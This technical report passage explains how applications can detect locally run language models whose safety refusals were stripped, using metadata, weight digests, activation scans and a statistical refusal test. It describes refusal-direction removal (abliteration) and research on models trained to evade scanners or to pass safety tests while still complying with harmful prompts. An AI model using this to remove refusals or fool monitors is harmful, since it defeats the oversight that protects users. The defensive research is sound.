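
AMS missed more than half of the uncensored models either way. Hurtado had an interest in the new method doing better, and the set is still small, but the 95% interval for the combined method's detection rate, 81% to 96%, is well above the AMS baseline's, 30% to 56%. Hurtado also excluded 14 models whose labels suggested they had been stripped but which still refused, so these rates apply only to successful stripping.

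Hurtado's activation measure is the ratio

ρ = gap in the tested model / gap in the reference model

Each gap is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, measured along the *reference* model's refusal direction and averaged over the middle layers. An intact model should score near 1 and a fully abliterated one near 0. Because the direction is fixed, separating the prompts along some other direction doesn't raise the tested model's score. Hurtado also used 500 pairs instead of 16 and matched the harmless prompts to the harmful ones by topic and leading verb, which should reduce the birdhouse problem.

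This may still not be enough to detect the altered Gemma. If its gap had rotated without shrinking, the ratio would roughly equal the cosine similarity, about 0.7 to 0.85, which is above Hurtado's cutoff of 0.5 for this measure alone.

The weight measure is meant to catch such cases. It calculates what fraction of the squared difference between two models' matrices lies in a single direction, so it is closely related to the largest singular value in the previous section. It doesn't distinguish edits that remove refusals from edits that add them. One model that Hurtado had retrained to refuse everything scored 1, the maximum.

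Hurtado's harmless set included no quantized models, so it is unclear whether the combined method works on 4-bit files. In the idealised matrix from the previous section, abliteration alone gives a weight measure of 1. Rounding to 8 bits lowers the measure to about 0.9, but rounding to 4 bits lowers it to about 0.03 because it adds so much error in other directions. Hurtado's cutoff for the weight measure alone is 0.5, so a 4-bit file would need a new cutoff or a reference rounded in the same way.

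The method also depends on a trustworthy reference. Choosing the wrong reference by mistake may do little harm. Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the base model instead of the official chat version and still detected it. But if the person who supplies a stripped model also chooses the reference, the comparison is worthless, so an application should get the reference, or its signed digest, from the original developer. Hurtado also showed that someone with full control of a model can train it to evade both measures while it continues to comply.

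Other recent scanners are less ready for this job. *N-GLARE* (2025) compares how activations change with ordinary prompts and with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Among versions of Qwen3-4B, the better-aligned models showed a clearer separation between the two. *Silent Alarm* (2026) estimates which internal information can influence a model's later words, and uses this to compare safety across models and quantization levels. According to *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026), this method distinguished harmful from harmless requests well in healthy models but not in an abliterated model that no longer refused. That is promising, but a result from one abliterated model is weak evidence about the thousands in circulation.

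*Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure* (2026), a company preprint, reports that models stripped of safety alignment with several tools differed from their originals by 7.6 to over 2,300 times the acceptance threshold of the instrument used. The company has applied for patents on the technique, so the result needs independent confirmation. Even if the result is confirmed, a large difference would show only that a model had changed, which doesn't establish that it had stopped refusing harmful requests.

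Combining a scan with a test of the model's replies covers more cases, but it doesn't prove that refusals are robust. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models that behaved safely in ordinary tests but gave harmful replies to 54–86% of prompts when the researchers slightly altered their activations. The original models did so for 3–48% of prompts under these attacks. An ordinary user won't alter activations, so the finding matters less for a warning than for a claim that a model is safe.

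### Running a scan on a user's device

The main obstacle is getting access to the activations. The documented Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio requests that a metadata probe uses don't return activations from the middle layers. AMS loads models itself through Hugging Face's software and has no documented option for reading a GGUF file. An application could include its own modified runtime or convert the file, but either would take a lot of engineering for a warning feature. Downloading and scanning the full-precision version instead would test a different file from the one the user runs.

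Scanning also requires a lot of memory. Messenger recommends a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and 16 gigabytes for a 3-billion-parameter model. Loading the weights at 4 bits reduces the memory needed for an 8-billion-parameter model to about 6 gigabytes, including about 2 for the stored activations, but the runtime may already have another copy of the model in memory.

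The advertised scan time of 10 to 40 seconds is for an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre card, and the documentation warns that the scan is significantly slower on an ordinary processor. But the scan uses little text. If each of the 96 prompts is about 15 tokens long, a laptop that reads 30 tokens a second would need less than a minute, not counting the time to load the model. Hurtado ran every experiment on a single Apple computer with 64 gigabytes of memory and completed only 71 of the 273 models in the collection. That computer is consumer hardware, but far more powerful than the average laptop.

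Limited evidence suggests that quantization has little effect on the scan's scores. In Messenger's tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rounding to 4 bits changed the harmful-content score from 5.67 to 5.42, and the largest change for any concept was 4.4%. Dolphin-2.9 scored 1.32 both before and after. These measurements came from an earlier round of testing and lack confidence intervals, and the paper reports no results for a quantized abliterated model. The tests also didn't cover the various ways that the GGUF formats on users' machines round weights.

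All the official releases in the 14-model set date from 2024, and none has more than 9 billion parameters. Newer models often reason at length before answering, and Hurtado notes that in some reasoning models the decision to refuse happens in the generated reasoning, after the last token of the prompt. A scanner that stops at that token could miss a change in that decision process.

An application that includes AMS should use the numerical scores and ignore the tool's overall label. The sample output in the documentation labels a model that passes "SAFE", but a scan can't establish that a model is safe. Exit code 2 means a warning about the separation in the paper but a failed identity check in the documentation, so a program that follows the wrong one could tell a user that an official release is fake.

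For most applications, the scan isn't worth the effort, because a developer can send the model a few test requests without access to its layers. Where a developer already controls the runtime, a low score is a good reason to run those requests promptly. They are still needed after a high score, because DarkIdol and the abliterated Gemma both scored above 4.5 and carried out nearly all of Messenger's requests.

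## Testing whether the model refuses

The most direct way to learn how a model responds to harmful requests is to send it some and read the replies. This works even on a model file with no name or history. The test produces a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model carries out. That rate depends heavily on the requests, the settings and the rule for judging answers, so a developer should choose all three before testing.

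### How differently stripped and official models behave

A short test is useful only if stripped and unstripped models behave very differently, and they do. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or cards contained terms such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". Removing duplicates and models that don't generate text left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. This total may include models that aren't stripped, because the search kept ambiguous cases and a role-play model may still refuse harmful requests.

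From these, a script chose 20 models that could run locally and appeared to be modified, favouring large and recent ones in each family. Sokhansanj compared them with five official releases: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters, a Mistral Small model and a distilled DeepSeek model. Each model received 50 unsafe requests drafted by DeepSeek R1 and edited by Sokhansanj. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the official ones with 19.2%.

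Later papers often cite about 74% and 19% instead, which match the 74.1% and 18.8% in Sokhansanj's preprint of September 2025. The preprint used a distilled DeepSeek model to judge the answers. The published article used GPT-5, which agreed much better with human labels, so the published figures are preferable.

These results have limits for detecting stripped models on a user's device. The smallest modified models tested have about 14 billion parameters, whereas the most common size in the collection is about 8 billion, so the study provides little evidence about the models that laptops usually run. Compliance also varied among the five official releases, with the DeepSeek model complying with 39% of the requests and none of the other four exceeding 18%.

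Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, provides newer and larger measurements, including three official models released in 2026.

| | Sokhansanj | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Official models | 5 | 10 |
| Publicly available modified models | 20 | 8 |
| Harmful requests | 50 | 972 |
| Choice of each token | Partly random | Always the most probable |
| Longest answer | 5,000 tokens | 512 tokens |
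| Judge | GPT-5 | WildGuard, a trained classifier |
| Result for official models | 19.2% complied | 19.8% not refused |
| Result for modified models | 80.0% complied | 93.6% not refused |

The last two rows measure slightly different things, because an answer that isn't a refusal can still be harmless. Young ran another classifier on the non-refusal answers from models edited for the main study, and it labelled 75.1% of those answers harmful.

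Refusal rates also varied widely around the averages. Among Young's official models, they ranged from 55.7% for Mistral-Small-2409, a 2024 release, to 89.9% for Qwen3.8-27B. All three 2026 models refused at least 88% of the requests. One public stripped version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, and another refused 26.4%. One of Young's own attempts to strip Gemma-4-31B failed, leaving a model that refused 90.1% of the requests, compared with 89.3% for the original. A refusal test would show this even if the model were labeled "abliterated".

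### Choosing the requests

A reasonable first test uses ten harmful requests and ten harmless ones. The harmful requests should come from separate categories, such as fraud, malicious software, weapons and planned violence, because similar requests would mostly measure the same thing.

Each harmful request should state its harmful purpose. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated reason for a request changed from causing harm to doing research, although the technical content stayed the same. A research excuse would therefore make official models look more like stripped ones. It isn't needed to get stripped models to comply, since the two in the pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

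Some subjects separate the groups better than others. The models in the pilot refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but carried out roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. The official models Sokhansanj tested complied relatively often with requests that conflict with Chinese rules on social stability. Developers and countries disagree about whether a model should refuse political requests, so an application should leave these requests out of its test.

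The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones in subject, length and wording. For instance, a fraud request could be paired with one about ordinary business correspondence. The harmless requests show whether the model is working. If it refuses all 20 requests or answers them all with gibberish, the test provides little evidence of how it treats harmful ones, and the application should record the behaviour as untested.

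### Fixing the settings

The application should send every request through the runtime's chat interface, which applies the model's chat template. If it sends bare text, a chat model may continue the request as though it were a document, and the test would record a failure to refuse that the user would never encounter.

The test should use the user's normal system prompt. For the "homework-helper" model in the earlier example, that means including the tutor prompt. A second run with a neutral prompt, such as Young's "You are a helpful assistant.", would show whether the tutor prompt affects refusals and allow a fairer comparison with results for the official release.

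Runtimes usually pick each token partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model pick the most probable token every time, so the result is almost perfectly repeatable. However, the test then covers only the model's most likely reply, and a model that refuses at temperature zero may sometimes comply in normal use.

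Models that reason before answering can use up the whole output limit before the answer begins. Young switched reasoning off. If a runtime doesn't allow that, the application should raise the limit and judge only the final answer.

Limiting each answer to about 150 tokens keeps the test short and still shows how most answers begin. Twenty answers are then at most 3,000 tokens, which take five minutes on a computer that generates 10 tokens a second. Each request should start a new conversation so that one refusal doesn't influence the next reply. The application should also disconnect tools such as file access and web browsing, because a model that complies with a harmful request could use them to start acting on it.

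### Judging the answers

The method that takes the least compute is to search the answer for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that". Messenger did this, as did Lin and colleagues. It runs instantly on any computer, but it only checks for the wording of a refusal, not whether the model actually refused.

In the counter-terrorism pilot, 15% of answers warned about the request and then provided the content. A phrase search would count many of these as refusals. It makes the same mistake with answers that end in a disclaimer, which stripped models still seem to add. Across Young's eight public stripped releases, a search of the full answers for 33 phrases counted 22.9% of them as refusals, while WildGuard counted 6.4%.

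Reading less of the answer reduces this error. Across the 42 models Young edited for the main comparison, a search of the first 100 tokens gave nearly the same average refusal rate as WildGuard. But for individual models, the two rates differed by an average of 7 percentage points, in both directions. A short limit can also miss harmful content that comes after a warning.

A trained classifier such as WildGuard reads the request and the answer together, so it can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar words. It may be less reliable on stripped models, which may produce kinds of answers that were rare in its training data. Young had no human labels to check WildGuard against, so the 6.4% is also an unverified estimate, though probably closer to the truth. Young cites an earlier comparison that measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement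 expected by chance. Phrase matching scored 0.37, WildGuard 0.61, and language models fine-tuned as judges about 0.81.

The third option is to give a general language model a written definition of compliance and ask it to apply it. Sokhansanj compared five such judges with his own labels on 300 answers:

| Judge model | Agreement on whether the answer complied |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3% |
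| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% |

GPT-5's score is impressive, though it only measures agreement with one person. GPT-5 is also impractical for this use because the application would have to send harmful text to an outside company, which defeats the purpose of running a model locally. Llama-3.3-70B is too large for most laptops and was wrong about three answers in ten. A small classifier trained for this one task is more promising than a small general model, and the model under test should never judge its own answers.

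Some answers don't fit either label:

| Answer | Likely result of a phrase search | Better label |
|---|---|---|
| Warning followed by the requested content | Refused | Complied |
| Safe information on a related subject | Complied | Refused |
| Vague agreement with no useful content | Complied | Unclear |
| Nothing at all | Complied | Invalid |
| Repetition or nonsense | Complied | Invalid |

Studies differ in how they count empty and nonsensical answers. Sokhansanj counts them as non-compliance, whereas Young's breakdown of outcomes counts them as not refused. The word "evasion" is also ambiguous. In *Safety Divide*, a study of 17 open models by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), it means getting around the model's own safety rules to produce harmful content, but many readers would take it to mean dodging the question.

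Broken answers are rare, making up about 3% of the modified models' answers in Sokhansanj's study and at most 0.6% for any original model or main edited model in Young's. But a badly converted file could produce many, and two can change the result of a test with ten harmful requests.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two judges and a strict rule for counting compliance. An application could similarly use a phrase search and a small classifier, and mark an answer as unclear when they disagree. If a model gives four refusals, three clear compliances and three unclear answers, the true number of refusals could be from four to seven. If the threshold falls inside that range, the application should run more requests or report the behaviour as untested.

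### Discarding the text

A model that doesn't refuse the test request writes something harmful on the user's computer. The application can keep that text short by reading the answer as it arrives and stopping the model once it's clear whether it is refusing. It can also choose requests that would give little practical help even if answered in full. A request for a crude fraud shows that a model doesn't refuse just as well as a request for a dangerous recipe does. The test should never include sexual material involving children.

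The application should hold the answers only in memory, delete them once it has labelled them, and keep just the labels, the test version, the settings and the model's digest. It should also turn off its own chat history and crash reports for these requests. The runtime may write separate logs, which the developer has to check. Among researchers, Young keeps such answers private and *Door-in-the-Face* withholds those from its harmful category. Sokhansanj published his for transparency, but an application has no comparable reason to keep them.

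The test requests can also get the user into trouble. On an office computer, monitoring software might record a question about malware and attribute it to the employee. If Ollama is forwarding messages to a remote model, the test would send ten harmful requests to another company, possibly under the user's account, which the company could then suspend. The application should therefore explain the test and ask permission before running it, and skip remote models by default.

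### What ten answers can show

Suppose the application flags a model as rarely refusing if it refuses five or fewer of the ten harmful requests. If the requests are independent and the model refuses each with probability p, the chance of exactly k refusals is

P(k) = C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests from ten.

An official model that refuses 80% of such requests has a 2.64% chance of refusing exactly five of the ten short questions, a 0.55% chance of refusing four, and a 0.09% chance of refusing three or fewer. The total chance of wrongly flagging it is therefore 3.3%. A stripped model that refuses 25% escapes the flag only if it refuses six or more, which happens 2.0% of the time.

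False flags become much more likely if the official model refuses less often. An unmodified model that refuses 43% of the time has a 78% chance of being flagged. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused at roughly this rate in Messenger's test.

The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent. If the ten were five pairs of near-duplicates, and the model always refused both requests in a pair or neither, the chance of wrongly flagging the 80% model would rise from 3% to 6%, and the chance of missing the 25% model would rise from 2% to 10%.

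At temperature zero, almost all the randomness in the result comes from which ten requests the developer chose, so running the same ten again won't correct an unlucky choice. If an application always uses the same requests, an official model wrongly flagged for one user will usually be wrongly flagged for others with the same file and settings. The developer can catch these errors by running the test on popular official releases before shipping the application.

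### Why the threshold depends on the model

A stricter rule, such as flagging a model only if it refuses two or fewer times, wrongly flags fewer of the official models that refuse less often, but it misses more stripped models. The probabilities below come from the same formula.

| Refusal rate | Example | Flagged at five or fewer | Flagged at two or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | Average of Young's public stripped releases | Over 99% | 98% |
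| 25% | Partly stripped model | 98% | 53% |
| 43% | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, roughly, in Messenger's test | 78% | 12% |
| 55.7% | Mistral-Small-2409 | 48% | 2% |
| 80% | Typical official model | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 89.9% | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

Neither rule suits every model. For Mistral-Small-2409, flagging at five or fewer refusals is close to a coin toss, while flagging at two or fewer works well against a thoroughly stripped copy. For Qwen3.8-27B, a looser rule makes more sense, because flagging at two or fewer would miss about half of the copies that still refuse 25% of requests, with almost no benefit. One of Young's edited versions of this model still refused 40.4% of requests. Flagging at six or fewer instead of five would reduce the chance of missing that version from 17% to 6%, and would wrongly flag the official release only 1.3% of the time.

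The threshold should therefore be set by testing the official release that the file appears to derive from, using the same requests and settings. The family name alone is not specific enough, because refusal rates can vary within a family. Mistral-Small-3.2 refused 73.6% of Young's requests, 18 percentage points more than its 2024 predecessor. Size may matter too. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 complied with at most 18% of Sokhansanj's requests, far less than the 8-billion-parameter version did in Messenger's test, although the two tests were different.

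Ten requests aren't enough when an official release refuses only 43% of them. If the application sent 20 requests and flagged any model that refused four or fewer, it would wrongly flag that release about 3% of the time. A stripped copy that refuses 6.4% of requests would go unflagged less than 1% of the time. The extra ten answers would take another two and a half minutes at the speed assumed above.

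The method of judging refusals has to match as well. If the phrase search makes the same stripped models appear to refuse 22.9% of requests instead of 6.4%, the rule of two or fewer refusals catches only 59% of them.

If the application can't identify the official release, it has no baseline for comparison. It can still report that the model refuses very few requests, but it can't tell whether the model used to refuse more. How to combine this result with the evidence about the model's origin is a separate decision.

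### Requests that the model has seen before

A fixed list of requests is easy to defeat, because anyone can extract it from the application and train a stripped model to refuse those requests while complying with all others. Publishers of uncensored models have little reason to do this, but someone passing off a stripped model as official might. Well-known public test sets are even easier to defeat, because one round of training would defeat the check in every application that uses them.

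Familiar requests can also make a model look more compliant than it is, because people may have used the same requests to remove its refusals. Sokhansanj avoided widely used test sets for this reason. Young found that 44 of the 972 harmful requests matched ones in the dataset used to edit the models, and reported the results both with and without them.

Drawing the requests at random from a large pool makes evasion harder. Suppose the pool contains 500 requests, and someone has trained a stripped model to refuse 100 of them. If it refuses 5% of the others, its overall refusal rate is 24%, and the rule of five or fewer refusals still catches it about 98% of the time. Training it to refuse the whole pool would probably also make it refuse similar requests from users, which would undo much of the stripping.

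Random selection makes results less repeatable, so the application should record which requests it used. The developer also has to test official releases on the whole pool and balance each selection across categories. Regularly rewording the requests would also help. A model that refuses the published wording but carries out a reworded version of the same request should be examined further.

### What the result covers

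The test uses single requests in one language, each with a plainly stated harmful purpose. A model that refuses all ten may still comply if the user claims the request is for research, keeps insisting, or switches to another language. For example, GLM-5.2 might well pass this test despite the gaps CAISI found. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot also used one question and one answer, so the Combating Terrorism Center article treats its compliance figures as lower bounds.

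A model that carries out nine of the ten test requests rarely refuses requests of this kind. The test can't establish whether the model's instructions would work, whether anyone modified the model, or who did. The result applies only to the settings used, so the application should repeat the test if the user changes the system prompt, loads an adapter or installs a new version of the model.

Removing refusals can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with harmful requests. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a draft paper, compares official and abliterated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model on a forecasting task. The abliterated versions bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, and wrote longer justifications. Abliteration lowered Gemma's confidence and raised Qwen's. Someone who uses an abliterated model to think through an investment could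 get worse advice, even if they make no requests that an official model would refuse.

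## Combining the checks into one verdict

An application's checks may return a matching tag, a digest that matches nothing and a count of three refusals out of ten. The application should combine these results into a two-part verdict. The identity verdict gives the model's origin as "verified release", "declared modified" or "unknown". The behaviour verdict is "refuses", "rarely refuses" or "untested".

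A single safety score would not show whether somebody had removed a model's refusals. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official release, complied with 95% of Messenger's harmful requests. The abliterated Llama-3.1-8B, which had its refusals removed, complied with 93%, so the two models would get nearly the same score.

| Identity | Behaviour | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Verified release | Refuses | The official Gemma-2-9b-it, which complied with 5% of Messenger's requests |
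| Verified release | Rarely refuses | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, or an official base model |
| Verified release | Untested | An official release too new for the application to have results for it |
| Declared modified | Refuses | A failed attempt at stripping, such as Young's edit of Gemma-4-31B |
| Declared modified | Rarely refuses | The abliterated Gemma-2-9b-it, which complied with every request |
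| Declared modified | Untested | A file with "abliterated" in its name, whose user declined the test |
| Unknown | Refuses | Typically a repackager's conversion of an ordinary chat model |
| Unknown | Rarely refuses | A stripped model without labels, or a converted base model |
| Unknown | Untested | A model on somebody else's server |

The verdict "refuses" can cover both a model that refuses nearly every request and one that refuses four in ten, so the application should also store the number of refusals.

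The refusal test also needs a lower limit that applies to every model. It works best with a threshold taken from the official release, but a threshold based on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would let almost anything through. Someone could exploit this by naming a model that refuses few requests as a stripped file's parent. Hurtado demonstrated a similar trick against the activation measure. With an already abliterated relative as the reference, two stripped models scored 0.69 and 0.73, above the cutoff of 0.5. A simple safeguard is to record "rarely refuses" for any model that refuses two or fewer of ten requests, however many its parent refuses.

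### The order of the checks

The application should start with the fastest check. Reading the metadata takes a moment, computing a digest takes a few seconds to about a minute, and the refusal test takes about five minutes on a slow computer.

```
function check(model, settings):
    identity = result of check_declared(model)
    behaviour = "untested"
    digest = none

    if the application can read the weights file:
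        digest = sha256(weights file)
        if STRIPPED_FILES contains digest:
            identity = "declared modified"
        else if OFFICIAL_RELEASES contains digest
                and the runtime adds no adapter or control vector:
            identity = "verified release"
        if SAVED_RESULTS has an entry for (digest, settings):
            return identity, that entry

    if the model runs on this device and the user agrees:
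        behaviour = refusal_test(model, settings)
        if digest is known:
            save behaviour under (digest, settings)

    return identity, behaviour
```

The procedure computes the digest even when the metadata contains "uncensored". Somebody might have mislabeled an official file while comparing two models, and a digest match corrects the mistake. The digest also identifies the saved results, so the user doesn't have to repeat the same test.

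The developer can ship the application with results for popular official releases, which need testing before launch anyway. A user with one of those files and the standard settings gets both verdicts without waiting. If the user has added a system prompt, the shipped result no longer applies.

If a model is labeled as modified, the application can stop after the digest check and make the refusal test optional, because the identity verdict is already useful. The refusal test is most valuable for an unknown model, where no other evidence is available.

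The test can often stop early. If the rule flags a model that refuses five or fewer of ten requests, the result is certain after six refusals or five compliances. A stripped model that refuses 6.4% of requests reaches five compliances after about 5.3 requests on average, so the harmful-request half of the test takes around 80 seconds instead of 150, and the model writes about half as much harmful text. Unclear answers should count toward neither total.

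The activation scan runs last, and only if the application controls the runtime and the computer has enough memory. Messenger recommends the opposite order, scanning first and then running a behavioural test on the models that pass. That order makes sense on the data-centre card used in the study, where the scan took well under a minute and the 20 harmful requests took two to three minutes, but not on most laptops.

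A scan generates no replies, which is an advantage for a user who refuses to have harmful answers written on an office computer. A low score would justify offering the behaviour test again, but the behaviour verdict should remain "untested".

### When to repeat a check

A verdict applies to particular weights under particular settings. When something changes, the application needs to repeat only the checks that the change affects.

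| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The digest of the weights | Everything |
| The chat template or system prompt | The refusal test |
| An adapter, its scale or a control vector | The identity verdict and the refusal test |
| The server's address, or the model it uses | Everything |
| The application's list of known digests | The lookup, with the saved digest |

With Ollama, one request at startup detects most of these changes, because the digest in its model list should cover the settings as well as the weights. If that digest has changed but the weights layer's digest has not, the application can keep the identity verdict and repeat only the refusal test. An Ollama update is another reason to repeat the test, because Ollama formats the prompt with its own code for some models.

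Control vectors are harder to notice. A control vector is a list of numbers that the runtime adds to the model's activations as it runs. Debian's manual page for llama-server describes options for loading one, setting its strength and choosing the layers it affects. Refusal depends largely on a direction in the activations, so a suitable vector could weaken it without changing any model file. *A tour of llama.cpp's llama-server HTTP endpoints*, a blog post by mvysny, lists what the server's /props request returns, and control vectors are not on the list. Unless the application started the server itself, it may be unable to rule one out, in which case "verified release" covers only the file on disk, not everything that affects the replies.

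### How often a flag is right

The share of flags that are correct depends on the check and on how common stripped models are among its users. If b is the share of models that the check is meant to find, t the share of those it flags, and f the share of other models it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are right = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

Messenger's first test flags a model whose harmful-content score is below 3.5. It flagged 5 of the 7 base or modified models (71%) and 1 of the 7 official instruction-tuned ones (14%). Suppose people have installed 1,000 models, and 50 (5%) of them are base or modified. At these rates, a scanner using this test would flag about 36 of those 50 and about 136 of the other 950. Only 21% of the flags would be right, and the scanner would miss about 14 base or modified models.

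If 40% of the models were base or modified, as they might be among users of a role-play application, the same scanner would produce 286 correct flags and 86 false ones, so about 77% of its flags would be right. But it would also miss 114 base or modified models, which would make up 18% of the models it passed, compared with under 2% in the first case.

These percentages are imprecise because the two rates behind them come from only 14 models. The exact 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 7 runs from 29% to 96%, and for 1 out of 7 from 0.4% to 58%. At a base rate of 5%, the share of flags that are correct could be anywhere from 3% to 93%, depending on where the true rates fall in those intervals. Messenger also chose the models to cover different types, not at random, and declines to estimate error rates for the wider population.

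The same formula gives these results for other checks:

| Check | Flagged among target models | Flagged among others | Flags right at 5% | Flags right at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger's first test, 14 models | 71% | 14% | 21% | 77% |
| The same scanner in Hurtado's larger test | 35% | 6% | 23% | 80% |
| Hurtado's combined method | 90% | 11% | 30% | 85% |
| Ten-request refusal test, idealised | 98% | 3.3% | 61% | 95% |

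The rows aren't strictly comparable. Messenger's target group includes base models, while Hurtado's contains only uncensored ones. The last row is calculated with the binomial formula, assuming official models refuse 80% of requests and stripped ones refuse 25%, so real results would be worse. Still, at a base rate of 5%, most flags from any of the three scans would be wrong.

The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless models people use. With a threshold fitted to the whole set, Hurtado's combined method wrongly flagged 2 of 9 harmless merges and 3 of 26 harmless fine-tunes. These samples are small, but an application will probably raise more false alarms if its users favor merged models.

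Hurtado intends a flag to prompt a manual review, not a rejection. A home user has no reviewer, so the refusal test has to replace the manual review.

### Why the results cannot simply be multiplied

For each positive check, we can use Bayes' rule to multiply the odds that a model is stripped by t/f, where t is the fraction of stripped models the check flags and f is the fraction of other models it flags. Multiplying the ratios from several checks is valid only if the checks make their mistakes independently, meaning that among stripped models, and separately among the others, one check's result gives no information about another's.

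This fails badly in one case from Messenger's data. At the 5% base rate, the odds that a model flagged by the scanner is base or modified are about 36 to 136. The idealised refusal test has a t/f of 98/3.3, or about 30. Multiplying the odds by that ratio gives nearly 8 to 1, so a model that both checks flag would seem 89% likely to be base or modified.

But the one official model the scanner flagged was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which also rarely refuses. If the other false alarms are models like Mistral, the refusal test will flag nearly all of them too, and the true figure stays at about 21%. Weak refusal training causes both results, so the refusal test adds almost no evidence about whether anyone modified the model. It does provide strong evidence about how the model behaves, which belongs in the other verdict.

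Labels raise the same problem. The word "uncensored" may appear in the filename, the header's tags and the parent field because one publisher wrote it and conversion software copied it. In the invented population used earlier, where 80% of stripped models and 0.2% of ordinary ones had such a label, one match multiplies the odds that a model is stripped by 400. Treating the three copies as independent evidence would multiply those odds by 64 million.

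Two checks can also be wrong together if they share test prompts. Hurtado's activation measure is based on 500 harmful prompts from three public collections, with 379 from AdvBench, 63 from JailbreakBench and 58 from HarmBench. If the refusal test also drew on these collections, someone could distort both results by training a model on their prompts.

Hurtado combines two signals without assuming they are independent. The method expresses each signal as a number of standard deviations from a reference group's average, adds the two, and sets a threshold using models whose status is already known. The threshold therefore reflects any overlap between the signals. The signals tend to agree, since their correlation was −0.41 and stripping lowers the activation measure but raises the weight measure. Two working detectors should agree in this way, and the correlation doesn't show how often they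 make the same mistakes.

The activation and weight measures seem to miss different models. Heretic can remove refusal along several directions at once, which the activation measure only partly registers, but the weight measure still responds. All four models that the combined method missed were ordinary abliterations.

An application could calibrate its own checks like this, but it would need metadata, digests and refusal counts for a large set of models of known status. It would also need a threshold that suits its users, because Hurtado's threshold maximises the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate without accounting for how rare stripped models are. Until a developer has such data, the fixed rules above are safer than an untested percentage.

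### When the checks disagree

An official label combined with frequent compliance is the conflict most likely to cause a false accusation. The application should check the digest first. If it matches the official release, the verdict is "verified release, rarely refuses", and the likely explanation is weak safety training or none, as with a base model. The settings could also be responsible, so the test is worth rerunning with the standard template and a neutral system prompt.

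Without a match, the verdict is "unknown, rarely refuses". The application can then compare the file's refusals with those of the release named on its label. For example, Qwen3.8-27B refused 89.9% of Young's requests. If ten similar requests are independent, a genuine copy has about 4 chances in 10 million of refusing two or fewer. A faulty conversion or a wrong template is a more plausible explanation for such a result than chance. The application can report that the file doesn't behave like the release named on its label, but it should not change the identity verdict to "declared modified", because nobody has declared a modification.

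The opposite conflict, in which a model is labeled as stripped but still refuses, is fairly common. Hurtado fully processed 71 models from a registry built around stripped models, and 14 of them, about one in five, still refused. The verdict in this case should be "declared modified, refuses".

If a scan disagrees with the refusal test, the verdict on the model's behaviour should follow the test. When Hurtado edited one model to remove a direction at right angles to its main refusal direction, the weight measure reached its maximum, but the model still refused. DarkIdol passed the scan but rarely refused. A disagreement is a reason to send ten more requests, in case the first ten were unrepresentative.

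Two classifiers can give different results for the same answers because they measure different things. Hurtado rechecked the answers of 59 models with a second classifier, which looked for harmful content instead of missing refusals. The two classifiers agreed on 55 models. Three of the other four complied but produced nothing that the second classifier labeled harmful. The application's verdict should report only that those three models rarely refuse.

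### When the application cannot confirm which model is answering

Many applications connect to models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, so that the same code works with several runtimes. In OpenAI's documentation, each entry in the model list has an identifier, a creation time, an owner and sometimes a shutdown date. It has no digest, template or file path, so the application can't tell from the list which weights a name refers to.

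A model's name may be misleading for innocent reasons. Ollama's documentation advises people whose tools expect a model called "gpt-3.5-turbo" to make a copy of a local model, such as Llama 3.2, under that name. The owner field doesn't help much to identify the model either, since it contains an Ollama username or, by default, "library".

The application should therefore try the runtime's own requests at the same address. Ollama offers both interfaces there, and its own list should show the same digest for the copied model as for the original, which would let the application identify the model behind the name "gpt-3.5-turbo". A llama.cpp server may return the file path from /props. But a reply in Ollama's format doesn't prove that the runtime is Ollama, because mvysny notes that llama.cpp's server can imitate that interface too.

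A local address doesn't prove that the model runs on the user's device. Once a user has signed in, Ollama accepts requests for cloud models such as "gpt-oss:120b-cloud" at the local address and forwards them to the cloud. Ollama's own model list marks remote models, but the list in OpenAI's format has no field for this.

If the runtime's own requests fail, questioning the model won't establish its identity. Cai, Shi and colleagues tested ways to detect when a paid service has secretly replaced a model in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). They asked several models about their identity 500 times each. The models gave at most a family name and a developer, and direct questions about size or quantization succeeded less than 5% of the time. A system prompt saying that the model was Meta's LLaMA often made it claim to be LLaMA. Classifiers trained on the models' writing did no better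 than guessing at telling a quantized model from the original, with accuracy between 48.7% and 51.7%.

Cai and colleagues got stronger evidence from log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, but Ollama's documentation lists log probabilities as unsupported in its OpenAI-style chat interface.

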